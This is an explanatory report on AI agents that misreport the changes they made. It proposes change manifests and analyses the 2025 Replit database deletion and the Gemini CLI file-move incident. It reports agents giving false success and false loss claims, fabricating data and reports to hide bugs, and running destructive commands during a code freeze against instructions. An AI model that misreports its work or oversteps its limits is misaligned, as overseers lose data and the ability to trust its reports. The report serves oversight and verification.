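# Incidents where AI agents misreported the state they had changed

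## What does it mean for an agent to misreport a change, and what is a change manifest?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line or a database connection, and uses the results to choose its next step. People use agents to write software, sort files and maintain databases. They often leave the agent to work alone and return to its self-report, a short written account of what happened. This account can be false. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database and wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered. That same month, Google's Gemini CLI reported moving files to a folder they never reached.

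A false self-report matters because the reader often has little other evidence of what the agent did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of real conversations between developers and agents, notes that developers rarely follow each action, so the report often becomes the main account of the work for the developer and any later agent that resumes it.

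An agent misreports a change when it gives the user a false account of a system's state or of the agent's part in changing it. State means what the system holds at a given moment, such as which files exist, which rows a table contains, and which backups are available. An agent that cannot move a file and says so has failed at the task but has not misreported.

### How an agent acts and reports

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request. The prompt contains the user's request and a set of instructions. The model responds with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run something, such as a command that lists a folder. After a tool call, the harness (the ordinary program that surrounds the model) runs the command and adds the output to the prompt, and the model responds again. This loop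 can repeat hundreds of times, and it ends when the model stops requesting tools and writes a closing message, such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for". Bolin describes no separate step that checks this message against the files on disk.

The model writes its closing message from its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. In a long session the window can fill up, and the harness then replaces the history with a shorter summary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost when this happens. The same guide explains that a subagent, a second agent that handles part of the job for the main one, returns only a summary of its work. The main agent can therefore report changes made by commands it never saw.

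Besides text, a command returns an exit code, a number that signals success or failure. GNU's *Exit Status*, a page of the manual for the Bash command line, says that zero means success and any other value, up to 255, means failure. Some values have a fixed meaning, such as 127, which means that the shell could not find the command. GNU's *Exit status*, which covers a set of basic utilities, lists more than a dozen programs that depart from this convention in some way, and the college course notes *Command exit status* add that some badly written commands return zero even when they fail. Even an accurate zero means only that the command did its own job. On Linux, for example, a move command that replaces an existing file of the same name normally returns zero and prints nothing, because replacing the file is its default behaviour.

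An experiment in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much depends on such signals. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, for values that it could get only from a tool, such as an account balance, and made the tool return nothing usable. When the tool's response carried an error status, the model reported the failure honestly every time under the main prompt. When the response carried the status "ok" but a blank value, 45.3% of answers asserted a value or gave a false reason for withholding it. Other faults behind an "ok" status produced lower rates, down to 3.5%. Adding one sentence that required the model to declare the retrieval "OK" or "FAILED" before answering cut the overall rate from 14.10% to 0.87%. These percentages are for lookups and do not carry over to deletions or moves, but there too a model is much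 less reliable when it must infer a failure than when it receives an explicit error.

### What was commanded, what changed and what was reported

In any task, the command the agent issued, the change that followed, and the report the user read can differ. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on how agents can revise work in progress, provides notation for part of this distinction, describing an agent at time *t* by the pair (*E*<sub>t</sub>, *W*<sub>t</sub>). *E*<sub>t</sub> is the epistemic state, which consists of the agent's context, beliefs and accumulated information. *W*<sub>t</sub> is the world state, which consists of the changes the agent's actions have caused outside it. The agent writes its self-report from *E*<sub>t</sub>, but *W*<sub>t</sub> determines whether the report is true. The agent learns about *W*<sub>t</sub> mainly through tool output, which may be empty,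 ambiguous or wrong.

Human reviewers can also miss what a command will change. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing file access and found that approval prompts show users the command but not its effects. A user who approves a routine-looking request to run a setup script authorises everything in that script. The agent may not know what the command changed either, even after running it. In one case, an agent wrote "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file.

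An agent can also make a real change but describe it falsely. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to the wrong code repository and reported "Done". The right repository still lacked the change the user wanted. In another, the agent reported a fix as deployed and healthy based on a health check of the previous version. A log of completed commands would not have been enough to verify either report. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark that compares agents' claims with logs, state and output files, likewise notes that a completed log entry does not establish that the workspace reached the intended state.

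### Four kinds of misreport

The table sorts misreports by what the user would wrongly believe. All the examples are invented.

| Kind | Definition | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| False success | A report that a change took place when it did not, or took place differently | "I moved the photos to the archive," when they are still on the desktop |
| False loss | A report that data cannot be recovered when it can | "Those photos are gone for good," when they are in the recycle bin |
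| False denial | A report that the agent did not make a change that it did make | "I never touched the photos folder," after the agent renamed it |
| Wrong scope | A report that gives the wrong extent for a real change | "I deleted the 12 blurred photos," when the command deleted all 300 |

The term "false success" comes from Advani (2026), *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, where it means a claim of completion that the system's state contradicts. In one example, an airline agent announces a $686 refund that the database has no record of. Zhong and colleagues use "wrong scope" for actions, as when an agent told to delete only the files it had created deletes all the project's code. If the agent then reports the damage accurately, it has exceeded its instructions but has not misreported. This report therefore uses "wrong scope" only when an agent's account misstates the extent of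 a change.

The kinds of misreport can overlap, and none of them implies an intention to deceive. The agent may or may not have had the correct information. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) defines an overclaim by comparison with the agent's own tool records, which are already in its context. Some misreports fit that definition, while others faithfully repeat a misleading tool result. Rereading the conversation would not reveal an error of the latter type, so someone has to check the system itself.

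### What a change manifest contains

A change manifest is a list of every item a task altered, with its condition before and after, the action that changed it and the way to undo the change. No product involved in the incidents of 2025 and 2026 appears to have issued one, so any manifest for those incidents is a reconstruction. The term has a different meaning in *HarnessX* (2026), a system for improving agent harnesses, where a "change manifest" accompanies each proposed edit to the harness and includes a prediction of which tasks the edit will help.

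In an invented example, a user asks an agent on 1 March 2026 to move two invoices from a Downloads folder to an Invoices folder and to delete a duplicate. The agent reports, "I moved both invoices and deleted the duplicate. Nothing else changed." The manifest has four lines.

| Item | State before | State after | Responsible action | Evidence | Restore point | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
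| Downloads/january.pdf | Present | Now at Invoices/january.pdf | Move, 10:02 | Contents match | Move it back | No date |
| Downloads/february.pdf | Present | Now at Invoices/february.pdf | Move, 10:03 | Contents match | Move it back | No date |
| Invoices/february.pdf | Present, 240 KB | Overwritten by a 198 KB file | Same move, 10:03 | Contents differ | Snapshot of 10:01 | 31 March 2026 |
| Downloads/january (1).pdf | Present | In recycle bin | Delete, 10:04 | Listing of the bin | Recycle bin | 31 March 2026 |

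The agent did move both invoices and delete the duplicate. But the Invoices folder already held a different file named february.pdf, perhaps a signed copy, and the move overwrote it. This is the one change the user would urgently want to know about, but the agent's report implies that no other file was affected.

The evidence column holds the observation behind each entry, preferably from a read-after-write check, which inspects the system immediately after a change to confirm that it happened as intended. Writing only "verified" is not enough. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a paper on the supervision of agents, recommends that a record identify who or what did the checking, from which source, and how separate the checker was from the actor. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reported "All clean" after filtering a code checker's output down to one line, which established only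 that the check had run. With that line next to the claim, a reader could have seen that it did not show the code was clean.

A restore point is a saved earlier state to which a system can return, so an entry in that column means more than that a log exists. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. The earlier state must have been captured in full; the person or agent restoring it must already have the authority to write it back; and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log can meet only the first condition. The system must also save the means of reversal when it acts, because it cannot supply them later. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

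Restore points also cover only some changes and can expire. Anthropic states that Claude Code's checkpoints cover changes to files but not to databases or deployments, and its documentation adds that they do not track files modified by shell commands. A user who sees that checkpoints exist could reasonably but wrongly assume that they cover a deletion made at the command line. CodeBuddy, another coding agent, keeps checkpoints for 30 days by default, according to its guide, *Checkpointing (Beta)*. The manifest therefore includes an expiry date, because a change that can be undone now may not be reversible a month later.

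### Who writes the manifest

An agent could write the table above itself. The table would look more rigorous than prose, but it would rest on the same context as the agent's closing message. If nothing in that context indicates that february.pdf already existed in the Invoices folder, the agent will omit the overwritten file from the table, as it did from the report. An agent-written manifest therefore depends on the agent's beliefs, meaning whatever its context leads it to state. *Notarized Agents* (2026) argues that the actor "is not a reliable narrator of its own actions" and proposes that the services an agent calls should sign receipts for what it does.

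The system around the agent compiles a recorded manifest from observed changes. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, describe how to collect the data it needs. One program logs every request to the agent's tools and every response, another logs each shell command before it runs, and a third watches for files that appear, change or disappear. The agent can read these logs but cannot modify them. After the session, a script compares them with the agent's own record and flags actions that appear in only one of the two. It also compares details, so it would catch an agent that reports searching in one region when its request named another.

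YoloFS, the filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built, comes closest to a working recorded manifest for files. It logs each write, deletion and renaming together with what was there before, lists the net effects after every command, and holds all changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. They tested it with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks and mistook it for normal behaviour in the other three. In one of those three, a setup script overwrote two configuration files, and the agent judged the new contents safe. An agent-written manifest would probably have presented that change as part of a successful installation, but YoloFS listed both files as modified, and the user could still reject the change.

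A record can be incomplete even when the agent did not write it. *Hearsay* (2026), an audit of the records that agent harnesses write, found that 33 of 395 unaltered records could mislead a reader, mostly because the harness had left out tool calls.

### When a manifest can exist, and how to test its value

A manifest can take the form of a preview before execution, an entry after each action, or a summary at the end.

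A preview can stop a harmful action, but its "state after" column is a forecast. In Claude Code's plan mode, for example, the agent writes the preview itself, proposing a plan without editing source files. A system can make the "state before" column more reliable by checking what exists. In the invented task, checking the Invoices folder before the move would have revealed the name collision. Staging goes further, since the user sees the actual effects while the original files remain untouched.

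An entry written after each action records the observed results. It can't prevent that action, but it can influence the next one if the harness shows it to the agent or the user. Some products already collect part of the information such an entry needs. Cline, another coding agent, takes a snapshot of the project's files every time it modifies a file or runs a command, according to its *Checkpoints* guide. The snapshot preserves the earlier state, but someone still has to work out what changed.

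The summary gives the net result and arrives with the self-report so that a reader can compare the two. By the time it arrives, recovery may be harder, even if every restore point still works. When Waghmare and Sufi restored whole files from snapshots after another person had edited them, they recovered the original contents but lost the other person's edits.

Each incident raises three questions. Which line of a manifest would have contradicted the report? When could that line first have existed? Could the agent, the user or the company running the service still have acted on it? In the invented task, the line for Invoices/february.pdf contradicts "Nothing else changed". A preview could have contained a warning before 10:03, and an entry could have recorded the loss immediately afterwards. The user could have recovered the file until 31 March. After that date, the line would explain the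 loss but not help to repair it. Even when people could have acted on such a line, they would not necessarily have done so. In 80 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, automatic approval of the agent's actions was among the causes.

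## Why did Replit's agent say a deleted database could not be restored?

Replit runs a website where people build software by describing it to an AI agent, which writes the code, sets up a database and runs commands. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for business-software companies, was using it to build an app around a database of business contacts. Lemkin had forbidden any changes when the contacts disappeared. The agent said it had deleted them and told Lemkin that nobody could restore them, but Replit's rollback feature brought them back. The best-supported explanation for the false claim is that the agent had no access to Replit's backup documentation and answered confidently anyway. The cause of the deletion is less certain than most accounts suggest.

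### From the code freeze to the rollback

Gil reports in *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session* that Lemkin began posting about the project on X on 11 July, aiming for a working app within 30 days. About a week later he imposed a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. The freeze existed only as text, and the agent's standing instructions, in a file called replit.md, included the line "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission" and required the agent to show every proposed change before making it. In its own account of the incident, SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters and says Replit's architecture made a true freeze impossible to enforce. The agent could therefore still run the same commands as before the freeze.

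LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces Lemkin's posts with their dates. In one from 18 July, headed "Vibe Coding Day 9", he recounts the previous day's work and ends with the deletion, so he probably lost the records late on 17 July.

The agent first wrote that the database "appears empty" and that something had "cleared the data" since Lemkin last logged in, without mentioning any action of its own, according to 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*. It later wrote that it had run `npm run db:push`, a command that updates the structure of a database, without permission. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent confirmed that it had deleted the entire database during the freeze. It put the loss at 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies, as Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* recounts. These figures, which SaaStr and much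 of the press repeated, appear to have come from the agent. It could not have counted the missing rows by looking at empty tables, so it presumably took the numbers from earlier in the session.

According to Lemkin, the agent then wrote that it had "destroyed all database versions", that Replit's rollback did not cover databases, and that a rollback was impossible in this case. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports from his screenshots that the agent also told him no automatic backups existed. When Lemkin tried the rollback, it worked.

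His post announcing this is also dated 18 July. The false belief therefore lasted little more than a day at most. It may have lasted only a few hours, but the dates do not show when the agent first made the claim.

Accounts differ on who restored the data. Fortune writes that Lemkin recovered it manually. A Fast Company article, which University of Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes, credits Replit. Both may be describing the same event, in which Lemkin, a Replit customer, used a button that the company provided. Lemkin's posts, as LatestLY reproduces them, do not give the number of restored records, so they do not establish that every record was recovered.

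### The invented records were an earlier problem

Many retellings combine the deletion with other misreports by the agent. According to LatestLY, the agent had filled the app with about 4,000 fictional users. According to heise online, the agent had also used fake data and false reports to hide bugs, including a report that almost all systems were working.

The chronology does not support the claim in SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) that the agent fabricated reports and user data to conceal the deletion. According to Gil, the agent had already invented people and faked reports by day four of the project, several days before the records disappeared. LatestLY does not date the 4,000 users, but they are probably the same invented people.

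The agent's fake reports made the software appear to work, while its claim about the rollback made the data appear permanently lost. Their one practical connection is that, according to Gil, the agent had begun to overwrite the real database with fake entries by day four. Some of the records that Lemkin lost on 17 July may therefore have been fake. If so, the rollback would have restored those too.

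### What Replit could restore in July 2025

Replit had introduced database restoration two months earlier. Replit (2025) announced a "time travel" feature in its release notes of 16 May, for moving through a project's history and recovering from mistakes. Five days later, *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) explained how the feature worked. Soto wrote it for Neon, which then supplied Replit's databases.

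Each entry in an app's history, called a checkpoint, captured the database as well as the code. Neon recorded all changes to the data and typically kept that history for up to seven days. A rollback took three steps:

1. Replit asked Neon for a branch of the database at the moment of the checkpoint. A branch is a separate version that shares its unchanged data with the original, so Neon could create one without copying everything.
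2. Replit loaded the code from the same checkpoint and reset the agent's memory to what it had held at that time.
3. Replit made the branch the app's current database.

By this description, a command like `npm run db:push` could not have destroyed "all database versions", because it acts only on the current database. Neon would have recorded any deletion as one more change and kept the earlier data until the retention period ended.

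The information was also public. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes Replit's quick-start guide, which said that a rollback reversed "any database changes" made after the checkpoint. The Stack faults Lemkin for believing the agent instead of reading the manual. That criticism is partly fair, but Lemkin had asked the product about one of its own features, and most people would expect a correct answer.

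The error was more dangerous than its short duration suggests, because a rollback can usually restore only the last seven days. If that limit applied, the database's 17 July state could be restored until about 24 July. Had Lemkin believed the agent for another week, a rollback could no longer have recovered the data. SaaStr writes that the false information "nearly prevented data recovery".

The claim that the database could not be restored also continued to circulate after it was corrected. Analytics India Magazine reported that the operation could not be reversed. On 24 July, Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* still described a deletion "without warning or rollback". OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, refers to "permanent data loss" in text that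 appears to be AI-generated. A count of irreversible losses based on such records would wrongly include this incident.

### Why the agent gave the wrong answer

On 20 July, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". SaaStr gives the same explanation. SFist adds that Replit attributed the claim to "hallucination", a confident false statement by a language model. The database checkpoint feature was only about two months old, so the models behind the agent may have learned little or nothing about it in training.

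Missing documentation explains why the agent lacked the right answer, but not why it failed to say that it did not know. In an experiment by Sethi and colleagues, a model often invented a value when a tool returned a blank one, which suggests that this failure is common when nothing in the context shows that information is missing. The agent's context contained a serious deletion and apparently no information about restore points. For many databases, "unrecoverable" would have been a reasonable guess.

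The word "rollback" may have added to the confusion. In database work, it usually means cancelling a group of changes before the database has made them permanent, which cannot undo a finished deletion. Replit also used it to mean returning a whole project to a checkpoint. The two meanings might explain why the agent said rollback was impossible, but they don't explain its more specific claim that versions had been destroyed. The section on confessions discusses whether either claim was a lie.

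The error was easy to find once someone tested the agent's claim. Lemkin told Fortune that if he had known then what he learned later, he would have challenged the agent "and found out … it was wrong".

### How a schema push can delete data

A database's schema specifies which tables exist, which columns each table has, and what kind of value each column holds. Developers often keep the schema in a file alongside their code. When they edit the file, they need to update the database to match.

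A schema push does this in one command. The agent's messages mention Drizzle, a set of database tools, so `npm run db:push` was probably a shortcut for Drizzle's push command. According to Drizzle, the command reads the schema file and the structure of the database, works out the differences, then writes and runs commands in SQL, the standard database language, to remove those differences.

Suppose the database has a table called "executives" and the schema file does not. The simplest way to make them match is to drop the table, which deletes every row in it. Removing a column can also delete data, and so can renaming one, because the tool may treat the rename as a deletion and an addition. In each case the schema file can look reasonable on its own, because the danger comes from how it differs from the database.

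Developers had run into this problem before. In the support forum post *push keeps wanting to truncate my existing table data*, arush complained that a push was going to recreate the database and delete all its content. The code in the post included a warning that a push would delete all the data in certain tables unless their definitions were disabled first.

Drizzle's current documentation lists an option that prints the planned SQL without running it, although that option may be newer than the incident. Another option prints the SQL before running it, and a third asks for confirmation before any change, but both are off by default, according to a guide hosted by Mintlify. The "force" option instead approves every statement that would lose data. Nobody has published the settings that Lemkin's project used. Prisma, a rival tool, is stricter. According to its *Prototyping your schema*, the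 push command stops with an error if it predicts data loss, and the user must add an explicit option to continue.

### Did the push delete the records?

Most accounts repeat the agent's own answer, but its explanation contains a contradiction. The agent wrote that it ran the push after seeing an apparently empty database, and that it considered the command safe because Drizzle had reported "No changes detected".

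If the database was already empty, something other than the push had emptied it. The Drizzle message also suggests this. In the copy of Drizzle's source code published by Supermodel Tools, a push to PostgreSQL, the type of database Neon provides, prints "No changes detected" only when there are no SQL statements to run. A push that produced this message would therefore have deleted nothing.

The agent's empty results and Drizzle's finding that there was nothing to change are also consistent with each other. A Drizzle push compares only the structure of tables, so it treats a table of 1,206 executives the same as an empty one. If an earlier action had deleted the rows but left the tables in place, both observations would be explained, and the command the agent confessed to running would not have caused the deletion.

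Other explanations are possible:

- The message came from an earlier run, and a later push, after a change to the schema file, deleted the data.
- The agent misread a failed or misdirected query as an empty database, and the push then deleted records that were still there.
- Drizzle never printed the message, and the agent made it up when Lemkin asked for an explanation.

Public evidence does not establish why the agent said the database could not be restored. The Stack notes that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. His screenshots show what the agent wrote about its commands, but a command log with times and outputs would be much stronger evidence. According to SaaStr, the agent saw empty query results and then ran destructive commands, but SaaStr does not explain why the results were empty.

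Masad wrote that the agent "deleted data from the production database". His statement is stronger evidence than the agent's confession because Replit could inspect its own systems, but it does not identify the command. It would be equally true if an earlier action by the same agent had deleted the data. Gil reports that Masad also promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", which suggests that Replit had not yet worked out the full sequence. SaaStr's later account includes no postmortem findings.

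### A reconstructed manifest

The table below is reconstructed from the public accounts, with a column for each of the two main versions of events. The row counts come from the agent, and the expiry dates assume Neon's typical seven days.

| Manifest line (reconstructed) | When it could first exist | If the push deleted the records | If the records were already gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target database | Before the push | The app's only database, holding live records | The same |
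| Planned statements | Before the push | At least one that drops or empties a table | None |
| Rows before | Before the push | 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies | 0 and 0 |
| Rows after | Just after the push | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Responsible action | Just after the deletion | `npm run db:push` | An earlier action, not identified |
| Restore point | Before the deletion | Last checkpoint before the push | Last checkpoint before the earlier action |
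| Expires | Before the deletion | About 24 July 2025 | No later than about 24 July 2025 |

Lemkin would have learned from the target line that Replit used a single database for previews, testing and the live app at the time. SaaStr writes that it had never expected this. The Stack calls "production" a "rather grand term" for what it saw as a quickly built pet project, and heise online likewise describes a demo app, though one that held real data. The criticism is fair with respect to the business harm, which was small. But "production" is still technically accurate, because the agent did its development in the same database that held the live records.

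If the push deleted the data, showing the user the target database and the planned statements might have prevented it. The command's name doesn't indicate that it would affect the live database or delete anything, so a user could easily approve it as routine. A user would be much less likely to approve a line reading "empties the executives table, 1,206 rows, live data" by mistake.

Someone would still have had to see the preview in time. Lemkin seems to have been present, since the agent wrote that he had immediately answered "No" and "Stop", but that "it was already too late". If the system had held the command until he replied, he could have stopped it. A preview shown only to the agent would have offered less protection, because the agent had already been instructed to display proposed changes first and, by its own account, ignored the instruction.

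If the records were already gone before the push, previewing it could not have saved them. Counting the rows before the push would still have been useful, because two zeros would have shown that the push was not the cause and that investigators should check whatever ran earlier. The manifest could have prevented the loss only if it had covered that earlier action, which might have happened hours before.

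Counting the rows after the push would have replaced the vague statement that the database "appears empty" with a definite result when recovery was easiest, though it could not have prevented the deletion.

The restore point and its expiry date would have corrected only the false claim that the data was lost. An agent that believed it had destroyed every version would presumably have entered "none" in the restore column. In a recorded manifest, the entry would have come from Replit's existing list of checkpoints. Lemkin could then have seen that the data was recoverable and roughly how long he had to restore it.

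A good restore line would also include what a rollback would erase. According to the guide that The Stack quotes, a rollback discards every change made after the checkpoint, including the user's own edits and any new data. Lemkin wrote that he and the agent had rewritten core pages of the app on the day of the deletion. Restoring the contacts could have erased some of that work, depending on when Replit made the last checkpoint. The potential loss would have grown as people continued to use the app.

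The rollback also returned the agent's memory and conversation to the checkpoint, so the restored agent might have had no record of the deletion or of its claim that recovery was impossible. A manifest stored inside the project could have disappeared in the same way, which is a good reason to keep it elsewhere.

### What Replit changed

Masad announced most of the changes in the 20 July post. Replit had begun giving each app separate databases for development and production, and it was working on staging environments, where developers test a release before publishing it. The company would also make the agent search Replit's documentation and add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Masad offered Lemkin a refund, and Lemkin called the changes "mega improvements".

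Replit had the separation of databases in beta by 24 July. In its release notes, *August 1, 2025* (2025), Replit announced that the agent could now consult the full documentation and introduced a database screen that made the two databases easier to tell apart. Replit then added Plan Mode, which offered discussion "without initiating any changes to your codebase", according to the opening of its announcement as listed by PulseAugur.

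These measures address different parts of the incident. Separate databases protect live records from a mistaken command during development, even if the agent disobeys its instructions. Access to documentation can help prevent a false claim that data cannot be restored, but only if the agent looks up the answer and reports it correctly. Plan Mode lets a user talk to the agent safely during a freeze, but SaaStr doubts that it enforces the freeze, since the user can still switch back to the ordinary mode.

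Replit has since tightened the restrictions on production data. According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can read production data through a read-only copy but cannot modify it. Changes to the structure of the development database reach production only when the user publishes the app. The publishing screen flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on an updated copy of production, and waits for approval. This resembles the preview in the reconstructed manifest. Replit still uses Drizzle's tools to apply the changes, so the main difference is the checks around them.

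Some older apps may still be exposed. The same guide tells users how to check whether their development and production connections lead to the same database. On 8 June 2026, Replit shut down a group of older databases that copied apps had shared with the original apps.

The restore rules have changed as well. Replit states in its current data recovery guide that a checkpoint rollback "never touches your production database". Users instead restore production data to an exact time they choose, within the past seven days by default. Customers on the higher plans can extend this window to 28 days, and any customer can shorten it or turn it off. Users can inspect the old tables before restoring, which would let them count the missing records. The restore replaces the live data, and users cannot move forward again to recover what people wrote after the chosen time. Optional daily backups are another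 way to recover data.

An agent would be right to tell a user today that a checkpoint rollback cannot restore a production database. But if it concluded from this that the data was gone, it would repeat the error Replit's agent made in July 2025.

Even an agent that consults Replit's documentation can find conflicting answers about whether a rollback changes the database. The current guide states that rolling back to a checkpoint restores the development database along with the code. *Checkpoints and rollbacks*, an earlier guide, states that a rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects an extra option. An agent that relied on the earlier guide could tell a user that newly entered data was safe just before a rollback erased it.

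## What happened to the files Gemini CLI said it had moved?

A few days after Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database, product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Google's Gemini CLI to move some files into a new folder. The agent said it had moved them. When Gupta could not find the folder, the agent said it had lost the files for good, and news outlets reported that it had destroyed them.

Gupta later found the files in the root of the C: drive, the top level of the computer's main disk. "I did find these files in the C:\ root", Gupta wrote in the bug report, and apologised for the alarm. The quotation is second-hand, from a user called suttontom on the forum Hacker News, in a thread that frontpage reproduces. But Gupta had no obvious reason to invent a retraction of a story that had drawn wide attention.

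The agent misreported the files twice. It first said it had moved them to the folder Gupta had asked for, but they never got there. It later said they were lost, when they were in C:\. Nobody has established why they went there, although a known problem with quotation marks on Windows would explain it.

### From the request to the admission

Gemini CLI is an open-source agent that people use by typing commands in a terminal window. Gupta is a product lead at the security company Cyware, not a developer, according to the Mashable report reproduced in Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*. He was comparing Gemini CLI with Anthropic's Claude Code. He started Gemini CLI in a folder on his Windows desktop called claude-code-experiments and asked it to rename the folder to "AI CLI experiments" and move the existing files to "anuraag_xyz project".

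WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) and the Hacker News commenters who quoted from the session give this sequence:

1. The agent found that it could not rename the folder it was running in. It proposed creating the new folder and moving the files there.
2. It ran `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. The `mkdir` command creates a folder, and the two dots stand for the parent of the current folder, which here was the desktop. The name needs quotation marks because it contains a space.
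3. It ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. The asterisk matches every file in the current folder but not the subfolders. When the agent listed the folder afterwards, only subfolders remained.
4. It moved the subfolders with separate commands and treated the job as done.
5. Gupta looked on the desktop, found no new folder and asked the agent to reverse its actions. The agent searched for the files several times and failed to find them.
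6. The agent announced that it had "failed you completely and catastrophically".

In the admission, the agent guessed that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently" and wrote that its moves had "sent your files to an unknown location". The statement about the location was correct. The agent also wrote "I have lost your data" and called the failure irreversible, but neither claim followed, because a wider search may find files whose location is unknown.

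The agent said it could not search further because security constraints kept it inside the project folder, which was now empty. This was only partly true. According to Gemini CLI's *file system* guide, the built-in tools for listing, reading and searching files work only within a root directory, usually the folder where the user started the program. But the agent also had a tool for running ordinary shell commands, which it had just used to move files out of the project. That tool could probably have searched the C: drive for one of the missing file names. One commenter, clippyplz, noticed that the agent kept citing the restriction while seeming willing to work around it.

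### Gupta's explanation

Gupta published a post-mortem on 25 July 2025. Like the agent's admission, it begins with a failed `mkdir`. The agent did not detect the failure and continued as if the folder existed.

The Windows `move` command can also rename files. If no folder called final.txt exists, `move draft.txt final.txt` renames draft.txt to final.txt. Gupta reasoned that `move *` had renamed every file in turn to "anuraag_xyz project", each replacing the one before it, until only the last file survived.

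By this account the agent's main mistake was to omit a read-after-write check after `mkdir`. That criticism holds whatever the cause turns out to be. The rest of the explanation is much weaker. Gupta wrote in the post that he had "almost zero knowledge" of how the Windows command line worked, that AI had helped to analyse and write the technical part, and that he would welcome corrections from experts. In the later retraction he blamed the agent's responses and the subsequent analysis by Gemini and Claude for misleading him. (How far people can trust an agent's account of its own errors is the subject of a later section.)

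WinBuzzer and Mashable both repeated the overwriting story.

### The objections

Commenters in the thread on frontpage found several problems with it.

According to a commenter, layer8, when a wildcard matches several files, Command Prompt, Windows' older command-line program, does not move them to a destination that is not a folder. It stops with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". Another commenter, Ukv, independently quoted the same message. If they are right, the files would have stayed where they were if the destination folder was missing.

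`move` also does not normally replace a file without asking. A commenter, fireattack, pasted a test result in which Windows asked whether to overwrite the existing file. layer8 added that this prompt does not appear when the command runs from a batch file, a saved list of commands, and suggested that the agent might have worked that way. So the missing prompt does not disprove Gupta's account, but `move` would still refuse to combine several files.

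Gupta had cited Microsoft's documentation of `move` for this behaviour, but two commenters, gerdesj and magicalist, read the page and did not find it there. Gupta had also written that the renamed file would appear in the current folder. Another commenter, crazygringo, pointed out that the path in the command leads to the parent folder, so the file would have been on the desktop.

The account is easy to check, because if each file had overwritten the one before it, one file would remain. clippyplz searched the session's output for a leftover item with the folder's name and found none.

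If the first `move` had left an ordinary file called "anuraag_xyz project" on the desktop, Windows could not have moved the subfolders into it later. A commenter called llm_nerd wrote that such moves would fail and do nothing. The subfolders would then have stayed where they were, but the agent described the project folder as empty by the end.

`mkdir` probably did not fail silently either. Ukv wrote that the command reports its errors, and the agent would normally have received them, since Gemini CLI's *Shell tool (run_shell_command)* documentation lists the output, error messages and exit code among what the tool returns. An agent can overlook an error message, but the simpler explanation is that `mkdir` produced none because it had created a folder somewhere.

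### What Windows does when the folder is missing

What happened to the files depends on which command-line program ran the `move` command. In PowerShell, the newer of the two that come with Windows, `move` is another name for the Move-Item command. Microsoft's *Move-Item* page gives an example of moving a set of text files to a folder that does not exist. PowerShell renames the first file to the folder's name, then displays an error because that name is taken. The remaining files stay in place, and nothing is overwritten. A wildcard might behave slightly differently, because Microsoft's example passes the files to the command one at a time.

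llm_nerd described yet another behaviour, in which a wildcard move creates the missing folder and puts the files in it. This contradicts layer8 and Ukv. llm_nerd called it "easily verified" but showed no output, while the other two gave the exact wording of an error message, so their version is better supported.

It is also uncertain which program ran the commands in Gupta's session. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* links to a record it describes as the "full powershell conversation", which suggests that Gupta started Gemini CLI from PowerShell. But Gemini CLI runs the agent's commands in a separate command-line program, which on Windows in mid-2025 was probably the Command Prompt.

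Suppose the source folder holds three files, a, b and c, and no subfolders. The agent runs `mkdir` and then `move *`. The table shows what each account predicts.

| Account | Source folder afterwards | Desktop afterwards | Conflict with what Gupta saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta: no folder, and each file overwrites the last | Empty | One file called "anuraag_xyz project", with the contents of c | No such file on the desktop, and the files later turned up |
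| Command Prompt: no folder, so Windows refuses | a, b and c | Nothing new | The files had left the source folder |
| PowerShell: no folder, so one file moves and an error follows | b and c | One file called "anuraag_xyz project", with the contents of a | The other files had left the source folder too |
| llm_nerd: `move` creates the folder | Empty | A folder containing a, b and c | No such folder on the desktop |
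| Both commands worked, but in C:\ | Empty | Nothing new, because a, b and c are in C:\ | None |

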